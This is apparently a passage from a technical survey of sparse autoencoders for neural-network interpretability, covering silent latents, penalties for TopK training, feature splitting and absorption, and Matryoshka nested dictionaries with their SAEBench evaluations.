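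Only one of the 17 features had passed the usual test of recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, although the paper's abstract describes all of them as having passed. That one had a similarity of 0.92. The other 16 latents were poor matches that nobody would have relied on, so the figure of 17 makes the problem sound worse than it is.

Bal then retrained both SAEs under stricter control of the computation's randomness. This time 18 of the 22 features passed in the degraded SAE, and three of their latents never fired. In the good SAE all 22 passed, and again two latents never fired. The similarities were nearly perfect (0.986 or above), so these five cases are more troubling than the original 17.

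All five have the same geometric explanation. The toy network had stored some features as pairs of opposites, like those Elhage and colleagues found. Suppose feature 1 points along (1, 0) and feature 8 along (−1, 0). A latent pointing along (1, 0) matches both perfectly if the comparison ignores sign. When feature 1 is present, the pre-activation is 1 and the latent fires. When feature 8 is present, the pre-activation is −1 and ReLU sets it to zero. TopK selection doesn't cause this, and a ReLU encoder trained with an L1 penalty would do the same.

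Bal concludes that better training cannot remove the problem, which seems too strong. A second latent pointing along (−1, 0) would fire for feature 8, and these SAEs had room for one, with 128 latents for 22 features. If a second latent exists, a comparison that ignores sign may still match the feature to the first one. Checking the sign would reveal the mismatch without further experiments.

The silent latents were useless for detecting their features but could still be used to steer the network's output. When Bal forced the latent for feature 8 to a negative value, which the encoder could never produce, feature 8's output rose by 310 times the average change in the other features.

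TopK itself accounts for a smaller part of the problem. A latent can point in the right direction but repeatedly miss the top k because other latents have larger pre-activations, and Bal attributes most of the original 17 cases to this. Among latents that passed the 0.90 test, however, the first audit contained one possible case and the rerun contained one borderline case. The borderline latent had a similarity of 0.924, and tiny rounding differences between operating systems determined whether it counted as a silent match. All these counts come from one training run per SAE. On a published SAE for GPT-2 small, seven of 83 hand-written concepts passed a looser test, and one of the seven matched latents never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate.

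Baker and Li found that in their trained TopK SAE, the last latent selected typically had a pre-activation only 0.0001 larger than that of the first latent left out. Their SAE selects one latent in eight, so its values near the cutoff are probably closer together than usual. Still, a TopK SAE can treat one latent as present and another as absent when the two are almost equally active.

### Penalizing activations before selection

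TopK's loss has no term that would widen the gap between selected and rejected latents. Rejected latents get no gradient, so one can stay just below the cutoff, and a slightly different input may push it above. Baker and Li added a squared penalty on all activations before selection. Latents were then selected much more evenly, and the rarely selected ones, which had made up 75% of the dictionary, almost disappeared. But the explained variance fell from 90.0% to 84.6%, as one would expect, because the penalty also shrinks the selected activations.

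*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) tested two penalties designed to avoid that drawback. The first is an L1 penalty on only the activations that TopK rejects. For pre-activations of 2.1, 0.3, 1.4, 0.9 and −0.5 with k = 2, the penalty is the sum of 0.3 and 0.9, so it pushes both toward zero without directly affecting 2.1 or 1.4. Gated SAEs are similar in that their L1 penalty affects which latents fire but not how strongly they fire.

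The second penalty covers all the positive activations and divides their sum by their length:

penalty = λ (Σ aᵢ) / √(Σ aᵢ²)

where aᵢ is the activation of latent i after ReLU but before selection. Doubling every activation leaves the ratio unchanged, so the penalty gives no reward for shrinking them all together. The square of the ratio is roughly the number of latents that matter. For n equal activations it is exactly n, and for the four positive values above it is 3.0. Lowering it concentrates the activity in fewer latents.

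Both penalties apply only to latents that TopK selected for at least one input in the batch. The other latents get no reconstruction gradient to counteract a penalty, so they could easily die if penalized. On one image dataset, removing this restriction raised the number of dead latents under the first penalty from 40 to 2,514, out of 8,192.

Jacquier and colleagues trained their SAEs on the outputs of three image models, using two datasets and k values of 32, 64 and 128. They mainly measured how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another, giving more weight to strong activations. For each of the 18 combinations of model, dataset and k, they chose the penalty strength that scored best on separate validation data without making the reconstruction worse than the baseline's. The first penalty improved the score in all 18 combinations, and the second in nearly all. The table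 shows results on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, at k = 32. Class purity is the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common category.

| Image model | Measure | TopK | Penalty on rejected activations | Ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Image similarity | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| CLIP | Class purity | 0.220 | 0.278 | 0.232 |
| SigLIP2 | Image similarity | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
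| SigLIP2 | Class purity | 0.285 | 0.310 | 0.286 |
| Supervised ViT | Image similarity | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |
| Supervised ViT | Class purity | 0.244 | 0.384 | 0.310 |

The gains range from large to negligible depending on the image model. The similarity score uses the same image model whose outputs the SAE reconstructs, so it could favor an SAE that groups images the way that model does. This possible bias is less of a concern because class purity, which uses human labels, mostly gives similar results.

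The penalties also made the SAEs less dependent on the exact k used in training. An ordinary TopK SAE gets worse if it keeps more latents than it did in training, because the extra ones add activations that training never corrected. With either penalty, the error barely rose as the SAE kept more latents. When it kept fewer than in training, only the ratio penalty made the results less bad.

An ordinary L1 penalty on every activation did worse than a penalty on only the rejected ones. As Jacquier and colleagues strengthened the ordinary penalty, explained variance fell much faster, and the best similarity score was lower. So a TopK SAE can benefit from an L1 penalty, provided that the penalty applies only to the rejected activations.

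These experiments did not include language models, so it isn't clear that the same penalties would help there. The penalties could also make a badly chosen k more harmful. If the rejected 0.9 in the example belongs to a feature that is present, the first penalty trains that feature's latent not to respond to it whenever two stronger features appear.

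## Failures that both mechanisms share: splitting, absorption and composition

L1 penalties, L0 penalties and TopK all reward an SAE for merging features that occur together. For example, a "dog" latent may also include the "animal" direction.

### A parent and a child

Suppose a parent feature P and a child feature C have perpendicular directions of length 1, and C occurs only when P does. P could be "starts with S" and C could be the word "short". An SAE can represent the input P + C in two ways:

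| Representation | Active latents | L0 | Sum of activations (L1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | P at 1 and C at 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Merged | One latent pointing along P + C, at 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The merged latent's activation is 1.41 because P + C is the diagonal of a unit square. The faithful pair and the merged latent can both reconstruct the input perfectly, so they differ only in their sparsity penalty. Merging cuts an L0 penalty by half and an L1 penalty by 29%. The merged latent still has the lower loss when shrinkage is included. With λ = 0.4, an L1 SAE's lowest possible loss on this input is 0.72 with the faithful pair and 0.53 with the merged latent.

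Merging can also help under TopK, which has no sparsity penalty, because it frees a slot. Suppose k = 2 and the input also contains an unrelated feature D at strength 0.8. The faithful SAE uses both slots for P and C and leaves out D, so its squared error is 0.64. The merged SAE represents P and C with one latent and D with another, so it has no error. Merging would not help if k were large enough for every feature in the input, but SAEs on language models always leave some error, so a free slot is nearly always useful.

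When P occurs without C, the SAE still needs a latent for P alone. That latent has to stay off when the merged latent fires, or the reconstruction would contain P twice. An encoder direction of P − C achieves this, because it gives 1 on P and 0 on P + C. The latent's decoder direction is still exactly P, so checking only the decoder will show a perfect match.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proves that an L1 penalty falls with every step toward this solution. The proof gives the parent latent an encoder direction of P − δC and the child latent a decoder direction of C + δP, where δ runs from 0 (faithful) to 1 (merged). On the input P + C, the parent latent activates at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1. The reconstruction is perfect at every δ, but the activations sum to 2 − δ, so the penalty falls as δ rises. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer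 as δ rises, which most L1 SAEs don't allow. If its length is fixed at 1, the sum becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41.

L0, by contrast, stays at 2 along this path and drops only when δ reaches 1 and the parent latent goes silent. SAEs without an L1 penalty still reach this end result. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 on 12 perpendicular features. The parent occurred in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten features in 15% of inputs. An average input therefore had 2.14 features, slightly more than k allows. The SAE learned to use one latent for the parent and child together, which lowers the average to 1.90, below k.

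### Three kinds of merging

Feature splitting replaces one general latent with several specific ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for periods, commas and question marks, leaving no latent for punctuation in general. Each new latent's decoder vector also includes the punctuation direction, so the autoencoder can represent a comma with one active latent instead of two.

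In feature absorption, the general latent remains but doesn't fire on some examples of its feature. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on a small model of children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

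Feature composition merges independent features into single latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network that represents three colors and three shapes. Six latents, one for each color and shape, can describe any colored shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", can do so with only one active at a time. Ten colors and ten shapes would require 100 combined latents instead of 20 separate ones, so a larger dictionary leaves more room for composition.

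*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the specific categories is "none of the others". For example, the "female words" latent now covers only the female words that don't have their own latents. In both splitting and absorption, the SAE turns overlapping categories into separate ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) explains that the new categories barely overlap because any input in the overlap would activate several latents at once.

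Training may also get stuck in such a solution. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) considers a family of four dog breeds, with one latent that responds to Border Collies and another that responds to the other three. It proves that hierarchies like this create partial minima, points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't lower the loss. This may be why careful training doesn't remove absorption.

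### Absorption by degrees

A merged latent writes P and C in a fixed ratio, but real features vary in strength. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a post about similar L1 experiments, the parent's strength varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The parent latent then sometimes fired weakly as a correction when the child was present. Its activation was 1.14 when the parent occurred alone at strength 1, and 0.20 when the child was also present. The parent latent didn't fire when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75 with the child present. The post calls this partial absorption.

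Absorption can also happen when the hierarchy is imperfect. In another experiment, the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. With a penalty of λ = 0.005, the parent latent still fired when both features were present, but its activation was 0.61 instead of 1. With the stronger penalty of λ = 0.02, it didn't fire at all.

### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. They studied the first letter of words because they could check it without relying on the SAE. They gave the model worked examples, such as that "tartan" begins with T, and asked for the first letter of another word. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the activations indicates each letter.

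Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. For most letters, one or two latents clearly aligned with the probe, but no SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probe did.

One latent at layer 3 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). But it didn't fire on "short", which activated a different latent that responds to variants of that word. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as similar to the probe's S direction as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about the same amount along the probe's direction.

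Turning off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the answer S. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's S direction from the latent before turning it off, the effect disappeared. So the latent carried the information that "short" starts with S, and the model used that information.

They turned this case into a general test:

1. Find the latents that stand for a letter. Start with the single latent that predicts it best, and add another as long as each addition raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
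2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. For each such word, estimate how much turning off each active latent would reduce the model's score for the correct letter, compared with the average score of the other letters.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect points at least slightly along the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.
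5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including L1 SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and both L1 and TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose with width and with sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption on first letters in Gemma-2-2B and found a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with an average L0 of 40, compared with 0.05 for one with nested dictionaries.

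These rates are probably underestimates, at least for first letters. The test doesn't count words where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has moved the spelling information from the word to the position where it produces its answer.

Changing the sparsity of an SAE mostly replaces one kind of error with another. The first-letter latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. The best L0 was around 30 to 50 for some letters, while rare ones such as Z did best at the lowest L0 available. A narrower SAE has less absorption but leaves out more features.

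Other tests of width gave similar results. Karvonen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and made individual latents easier to interpret, but could make it harder to isolate a concept in a few latents. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that in their benchmark, absorption worsened with width for every design except nested dictionaries.

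Nobody can yet run a similar test without knowing in advance which feature to look for. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* proposed searching for pairs of latents that affect the model's output in similar ways but never fire on the same token. An absorbed latent and its parent should fit this pattern, but the method didn't work in practice. First letters are a convenient test case, and absorption could be rarer or more common among features that matter more. Chanin and colleagues were especially concerned about latents meant to detect bias or deception, where an unnoticed exception could be dangerous.

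### Taking latents apart

If the latents in larger SAEs are composed of simpler parts, it should be possible to recover those parts. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a language model's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE used BatchTopK and had 2,304 meta-latents, an average of four of which were used to describe each direction.

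Many of the decompositions made sense. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby broke down into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. One of the three meta-latents for Android was Californian cities.

Leask and colleagues tested the decompositions more systematically by having GPT-4o-mini describe every latent and meta-latent. They then showed it the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it which of five latents those meta-latents belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

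The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from a small SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate. This suggests that a large SAE's latents are partly combinations of the latents a small SAE learns.

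But larger SAEs also learn features that smaller ones miss. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, and found that 657 latents in the larger one had no close match in the smaller one, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure". Adding these latents to the smaller SAE usually reduced its error. Adding latents that did have a close match usually increased it, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. Some of the latents with a match closely matched several latents in the smaller SAE, as a composed latent would.

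It's less clear that the meta-SAE results are evidence of composition. Einstein was always a scientist, so "Einstein" and "scientist" are a child and a parent rather than independent features like "blue" and "square". The meta-SAE would decompose an Einstein latent that had absorbed "scientist" in the same way. GPT-2 itself might also have an Einstein direction that happens to overlap with its scientist direction. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so a large part of each latent may not be made of these shared pieces.

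*Broken Latents*, a follow-up to the post on toy models of absorption, gives cleaner evidence from a toy model whose features are independent. It trained an L1 SAE with eight latents on four perpendicular features, each present 20% of the time. Two of the four spare latents died and one duplicated another latent. The last one represented features 0 and 1 together, and when both were present it fired in place of their separate latents. So an SAE with more latents than features can compose features that co-occur only by chance.

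Such a test can easily go wrong. An earlier post, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, reported composed latents in a network with two hidden dimensions. A commenter then pointed out a flaw in how the data had been constructed. An author agreed that the true features of the first dataset weren't the ones the post had claimed, which meant the SAE hadn't composed anything.

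### When the parent takes over

A general latent can also replace several specific ones, as when latents for apple, banana and pear merge into one for fruit. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works out when this lowers the loss. The paper calls it absorption, but it is almost the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues meant by the term. They were describing a specific latent replacing a general one, as when the "short" latent fired in place of the "starts with S" latent in the first-letter task.

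Each child's direction is the parent's direction v, of length 1, plus a part of its own with length α. The children's own parts are perpendicular to v and to each other. If k children are present, the input is k times v plus their k separate parts. (This k counts the children present in an input and has nothing to do with the k in TopK.) An SAE with an L0 penalty of λ per active latent can represent the input in two ways:

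- With one latent per child, the reconstruction is perfect and the penalty is λk, so the cost is λk.
- With only a parent latent, the penalty is λ. The SAE loses all k separate parts, which adds a squared error of α²k, so the cost is λ + α²k.

Using only the parent is cheaper when λ(k − 1) is greater than α²k, or in other words when λ is above

λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

For example, suppose three fruits are present and α = 0.5. The threshold for λ is then 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. At λ = 0.4, one parent latent gives a lower loss than three child latents (1.15 versus 1.2). At λ = 0.3, the child latents give the lower loss (0.9 versus 1.05). As more children occur together, the threshold falls toward α² = 0.25. With only one child present, the parent latent always gives a higher loss.

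Zhang and colleagues checked the formula on synthetic data with 30 combinations of family size and α². They found the λ at which the parent began to give a lower loss for at least half of the inputs with two or more children, and in all 30 combinations it was within 15% of the prediction. The check computed the same two losses for each input and involved no training, so it mainly confirms that one typical value of k can stand in for a mixture of values.

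Trained TopK SAEs are a harder test because they limit the number of active latents instead of applying a penalty. In 12 of 16 settings, the switch from child latents to a parent latent came within one step of the predicted limit. The four failures all involved families of 16 children, where the SAEs kept a parent latent along with latents for the children's separate parts.

The formula's relevance to language models is less certain. If siblings exclude each other, as "apple" and "banana" do when the feature is the current word, then k is never more than 1 and the formula predicts no collapse. Zhang and colleagues' planned test on Pythia-160m also failed. They expected a correlation of −0.6 or lower between a family's threshold and its collapse, but got +0.41. They traced this to the effect of family size and developed a new measure based on decoder directions. The new measure gave correlations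 of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11 on families they hadn't used to develop it. This is reasonable evidence that the SAEs' directions reflect the families, but they had to define the measure differently for the two layers.

They also say that L1 training dynamics cause the kind of absorption Chanin and colleagues measured. Those dynamics can't be the whole explanation, because this absorption also appears in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.

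### Would tying the encoder to the decoder help?

In the parent and child example, the parent latent has an encoder direction of P − C and a decoder direction of P. If the encoder and decoder have to use the same direction, as in Cunningham and colleagues' 2023 SAEs, a latent that writes P must also read along P. Its value is then 1 on both P and P + C, so no threshold can separate them.

In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, tying the encoder and decoder directions in this way removed absorption completely. It also worked with ten features in nine dimensions, although the reconstruction was no longer perfect. This casts some doubt on one reason for untying them. Bricken and colleagues had found that separate encoder directions helped distinguish similar features, but absorption also requires the encoder and decoder directions to differ.

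When the same researchers trained tied JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, however, they still saw absorption or something like it. *Broken Latents* suggests that the number of latents is the reason. In toy models, tied SAEs recovered the true features when they had more latents than features, but not when they had fewer. In one test, an SAE had five latents for 20 features, and feature 12 was present whenever feature 5 or 7 was. The latents for features 5 and 7 each included part of feature 12, a fault now called hedging. A language model probably has far more features than any SAE has latents, so the toy models in which tying failed are more realistic.

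Tying should also protect TopK SAEs less, because TopK can drop a latent whose own value hasn't changed if another latent's value becomes larger. Suppose k = 1, and a tied SAE has one latent along P and another along P + C. On the input P, their values are 1 and 0.71, so TopK keeps the first. On P + C, their values are 1 and 1.41, so it keeps the second. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the P latent is inactive whenever C is present.

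*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different remedy, which is to add a loss term that rewards consistency across inputs. It attributes splitting and absorption to the way training treats each input separately, so that nothing requires the same latent to represent a feature every time it occurs. This explanation is compatible with the one based on sparsity, because a limit on active latents encourages this inconsistency and ordinary training has no term that discourages it.

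### Is splitting always a problem?

Some splits cause little trouble. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for words starting with L, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. A classifier that used both had an F1 score about 0.08 higher than one that used only the better latent. Anyone looking for these words can find both latents, and some people may want to tell the two cases apart. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* even says that ordinary splitting poses no problem for interpretability.

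That seems too generous when a concept splits into many parts. At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE spread each first letter over three latents on average, which is manageable. But if "punctuation mark" has split into dozens of latents and the language model uses the general concept, a researcher tracing the computation has to find them all and notice what they share. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right for every purpose, and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

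## Nested dictionaries, from December 2024

Small SAEs keep general latents and large SAEs add specific ones, but training several sizes takes a lot of compute and leaves researchers with several dictionaries to reconcile. In December 2024, Noa Nabeshima and a group led by Bart Bussmann independently proposed training all the sizes at once inside one dictionary. Both called the result a Matryoshka SAE, after the nested Russian dolls, and they published a joint paper in March 2025. The idea adapts Matryoshka Representation Learning, an earlier method that trains the first part of a list of numbers to be useful without the rest.

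### One dictionary, several reconstructions

The latents of a nested-dictionary Matryoshka SAE (a nested SAE, for short) have a fixed order. The first m of them form a prefix of the dictionary. Training uses several prefixes of increasing size, and each has to reconstruct the input without any help from the latents that come after it:

x̂ₘ = b_pre + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over the chosen prefix sizes m

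In their largest experiment, Bussmann and colleagues used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, so the loss was the sum of five reconstruction errors, plus the usual small term for reviving dead latents. One training step works as follows:

1. Run the encoder once on a batch of activations, and apply BatchTopK across all 65,536 latents.
2. Start the reconstruction at the baseline b_pre.
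3. Add what latents 1 to 2,048 write, and record the squared error.
4. Add what latents 2,049 to 6,144 write, record the error again, and continue in the same way to the end of the dictionary.
5. Add up the five errors and adjust all the weights to lower the total.

A latent in the first group affects all five errors, while one in the last group affects only the fifth. Each reconstruction extends the previous one, so the SAE decodes every latent only once per step. Even so, training with five prefixes took about 50% longer than training an ordinary SAE. Once trained, a nested SAE takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one of the same width, and researchers can also use a short prefix on its own.

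This loss doesn't limit how many latents fire. BatchTopK does that in the first step, though an L1 penalty or a JumpReLU threshold could do it instead. Nesting therefore changes what the reconstructions have to achieve without replacing the sparsity rule or varying k. Shorter prefixes have fewer active latents only because they leave out part of the dictionary. In a nested SAE with 36,864 latents and an average L0 of 32, the first 2,304 latents accounted for 22 of the 32.

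### Why the parent keeps firing

In the earlier absorption example, with parent feature P and child feature C, an ordinary L1 SAE with λ = 0.4 had a lower loss on the input P + C when the parent's latent was inactive and the child's latent reconstructed both directions.

In the nested version, the parent's latent comes first, and training uses two prefixes, one with only that latent and one with both latents. The L1 penalty applies to each prefix.

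| Solution on the input P + C | Loss, parent's latent alone | Loss, both latents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both latents fire | 1.36 | 0.72 | 2.08 |
| Parent's latent is silent | 2.00 | 0.53 | 2.53 |

When the parent's latent doesn't fire, the first prefix reconstructs nothing, and its error is the input's squared length, 2. When the latent fires, only C is missing. Keeping the latent off still saves 0.19 at full width, but that no longer makes up for the extra 0.64 in the short prefix, so training favors the faithful solution.

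The same thing happens with BatchTopK, where absorption is rewarded because it frees a slot for another feature. Suppose the parent's latent is in the first of five groups and the child's is in the last. Silencing the parent adds 1 to the error of each of the four shorter prefixes, or 4 in total. Silencing the child also frees a slot, but it adds 1 to the last error only. An SAE that is short of slots now does better to silence the specific latent than the general one.

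This protection fails when the parent and child latents are in the same group, because every prefix then contains both or neither, and the incentive for absorption is the same as before. The last group in the large experiment held 34,816 latents, more than half the dictionary.

The parent also has to come first, which the loss doesn't guarantee. Early places go to latents that remove a lot of error, which depends on strength as well as frequency. A parent that appears in 10% of inputs with strength 1 accounts for an average squared error of 0.1. A child that appears in 3% of inputs with strength 3 accounts for 0.27, so it might get the early place. The child's latent would then lower the short prefix's error by also writing the parent's direction, which is absorption again. Zhang and colleagues needed an extra assumption to show that the first latent lines up with the parent.

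Even a parent's latent in the right place can lower its prefix's error by leaning toward its missing children, a form of hedging.

### From a toy tree to Gemma

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 20 dimensions. The features formed a tree in which a child could appear only if its parent did. They trained an ordinary SAE and a nested one, both with a ReLU encoder, an L1 penalty and 20 latents, one for each feature. The nested SAE used ten prefixes per batch, one of which was always the full dictionary. The lengths of the others were drawn at random rather than fixed. In the ordinary SAE, parents' latents stopped firing when their children appeared. In the nested SAE, the parents' latents kept firing, and the decoder directions matched the true features with only slight mixing.

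This was a favorable test because it used the true number of features and the average number active per input, which nobody knows for a language model. The SAE had exactly as many latents as there were features, and the training procedure adjusted the L1 penalty until L0 matched the true average of 1.23.

The second experiment used the children's-story model (trained on TinyStories) in which the "female words" latent had stopped firing on "Lily". A nested SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, plus a latent for female names that fired on both. This clearly illustrates what the method is supposed to do, but one example doesn't show how often holes remain elsewhere in the dictionary.

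The main experiment used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Bussmann and colleagues trained five nested SAEs with 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens each, at average L0 values from 20 to 320. They compared them with existing SAEs of six other designs, keeping the order of the data and the training settings the same. These are the results at an L0 of 40:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Nested, with BatchTopK |
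|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The absorption rate fell by about 90%, while the unexplained variance rose from 28% to 30%. Some loss of accuracy is almost unavoidable, because an SAE without absorption has fewer active latents left for everything else at the same L0. At higher L0 values, the nested reconstructions damaged Gemma's predictions about as little as the others did. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the nested latents may capture more of what the model uses.

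They also looked for composition by training meta-SAEs on the decoder directions, as Leask and colleagues had done. For dictionaries with 36,864 latents, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the nested ones. The nested latents therefore share less with one another, but still a lot. Automatic interpretability scores were about the same for the two designs.

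### How much nesting to use

Bussmann and colleagues tried several versions of the loss, which can be adjusted to favor general latents more or less, in shorter runs of 200 million tokens. Weighting each error by the number of latents its prefix added put more emphasis on the full dictionary. This made the predictions as good as BatchTopK's but made absorption worse. Using three prefixes instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten improved absorption slightly but made the predictions and interpretability scores noticeably worse. Drawing prefix lengths at random worked about as well as fixing them.

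In another version, the reconstruction errors of larger prefixes could not change the latents in smaller ones. This version had less absorption at low L0, but its reconstructions harmed the language model's predictions more, and its latents were worse for classifying text. Early latents seem to benefit from training alongside the later ones.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later improved the treatment of dead latents. The usual auxiliary loss trains them on the full SAE's remaining error, but a latent among the first 128 has to reduce the much larger error left by that prefix alone. They gave each prefix its own auxiliary loss and found that this worked better, especially at low L0.

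### Eight tests in SAEBench

Most of the evidence for nested SAEs comes from SAEBench. For that benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The last column of this table gives the results for the widest SAEs on Gemma at L0 values between 40 and 200.

| Test | What it measures | Was the nested design best? |
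|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text from the reconstructions | No |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict when a latent fires from a description of it | No |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few latents classify a text, for example by sentiment or profession | Yes |
| Absorption | How often first-letter latents miss words that other latents have taken over | Yes |
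| RAVEL | Whether changing some latents alters one fact and leaves related facts alone | Yes |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects | No |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted cue from a classifier | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting one concept's latents harms only that concept's classifier | Yes |

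In RAVEL, for example, researchers try to make the language model say that Paris is in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French. For SCR, they train a classifier to recognize professions from data in which profession and gender always go together, so it learns to rely on both. They then delete the latents most closely tied to gender, typically 20. If those latents contain all the information about gender and little else, the classifier becomes better at recognizing professions.

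Below an L0 of 100, nested SAEs ranked fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered, ahead of only p-annealing and plain L1. They had the best scores on five of the other tests, with margins of 30–40% on SCR and absorption. Above an L0 of 200, they were often no better than the other designs.

Width had a more striking effect. As the dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most designs got worse at SCR, while nested SAEs generally improved. Absorption got worse in every design, but only slightly in the nested one. Splitting and absorption are more likely causes of the SCR decline than the fact that deleting 20 latents removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of deleted latents, the other designs still got worse with width. If these results hold more generally, nesting removes a serious disadvantage of large SAEs.

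The evidence is narrower than the number of SAEs suggests. The advantage on SCR didn't appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think such a small model may represent concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work. They may be right, but the main results then rest on one layer of one language model. The tests that need labelled concepts also examine only a small fraction of each SAE's latents.

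Two of the five wins, those on SCR and TPP, now look doubtful as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of SAEBench's measures and recommended that researchers stop using these two. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On synthetic data, the standard version of TPP had almost no correlation with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. The standard SCR test ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones.

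Sparse probing did much better in the same audit, especially a newer version that uses 113 datasets instead of five. RAVEL's overall score hardly changed when Chanin repeated the test with different random seeds, but RAVEL needs a real language model, so synthetic data can't show whether it measures the right thing. Chanin didn't audit the absorption test because it is meant to diagnose one fault, not measure overall quality.

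The audit also shows how hard the method is to tune. Chanin trained nested SAEs with one to four levels, using three random seeds for each. The versions differed reliably on only seven of 34 measures, four of them measures of reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best with each seed. The smaller differences between Bussmann and colleagues' versions may therefore be partly noise.

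### Can training remove the faults?

Bussmann and colleagues concluded that the faults of large SAEs are "artifacts of myopic training objectives" rather than fundamental limits, and that simple changes can overcome them. Their comparison supports the idea that the objective matters. The nested and BatchTopK SAEs had the same data, activation function and training settings, and changing the loss removed about nine-tenths of the measured absorption.

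It is less certain that training can remove the faults altogether. The incentive to use fewer active latents remains, and nesting outweighs it only for some pairs of latents. First letters are also an easy case, because there are only 26 and most are common, so their latents should fit easily in a first group of 2,048. A rare parent with even rarer children could end up in the same late group as its children, and nesting would then not protect it.

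The design also can't show that the language model organizes its features from general to specific. The loss rewards an SAE for putting broadly useful latents first, so it should produce such an order whether or not the model has one. A better test would use a network whose features are known. Bussmann and colleagues tried this with a chess-playing model, where the features are facts about the board. Nested SAEs were no better than the other designs at an L0 below 150, and somewhat worse above it. They point out that 150 active latents is a large number for this model, which has only 512 dimensions, but that doesn't explain why nested SAEs had no advantage at low L0.

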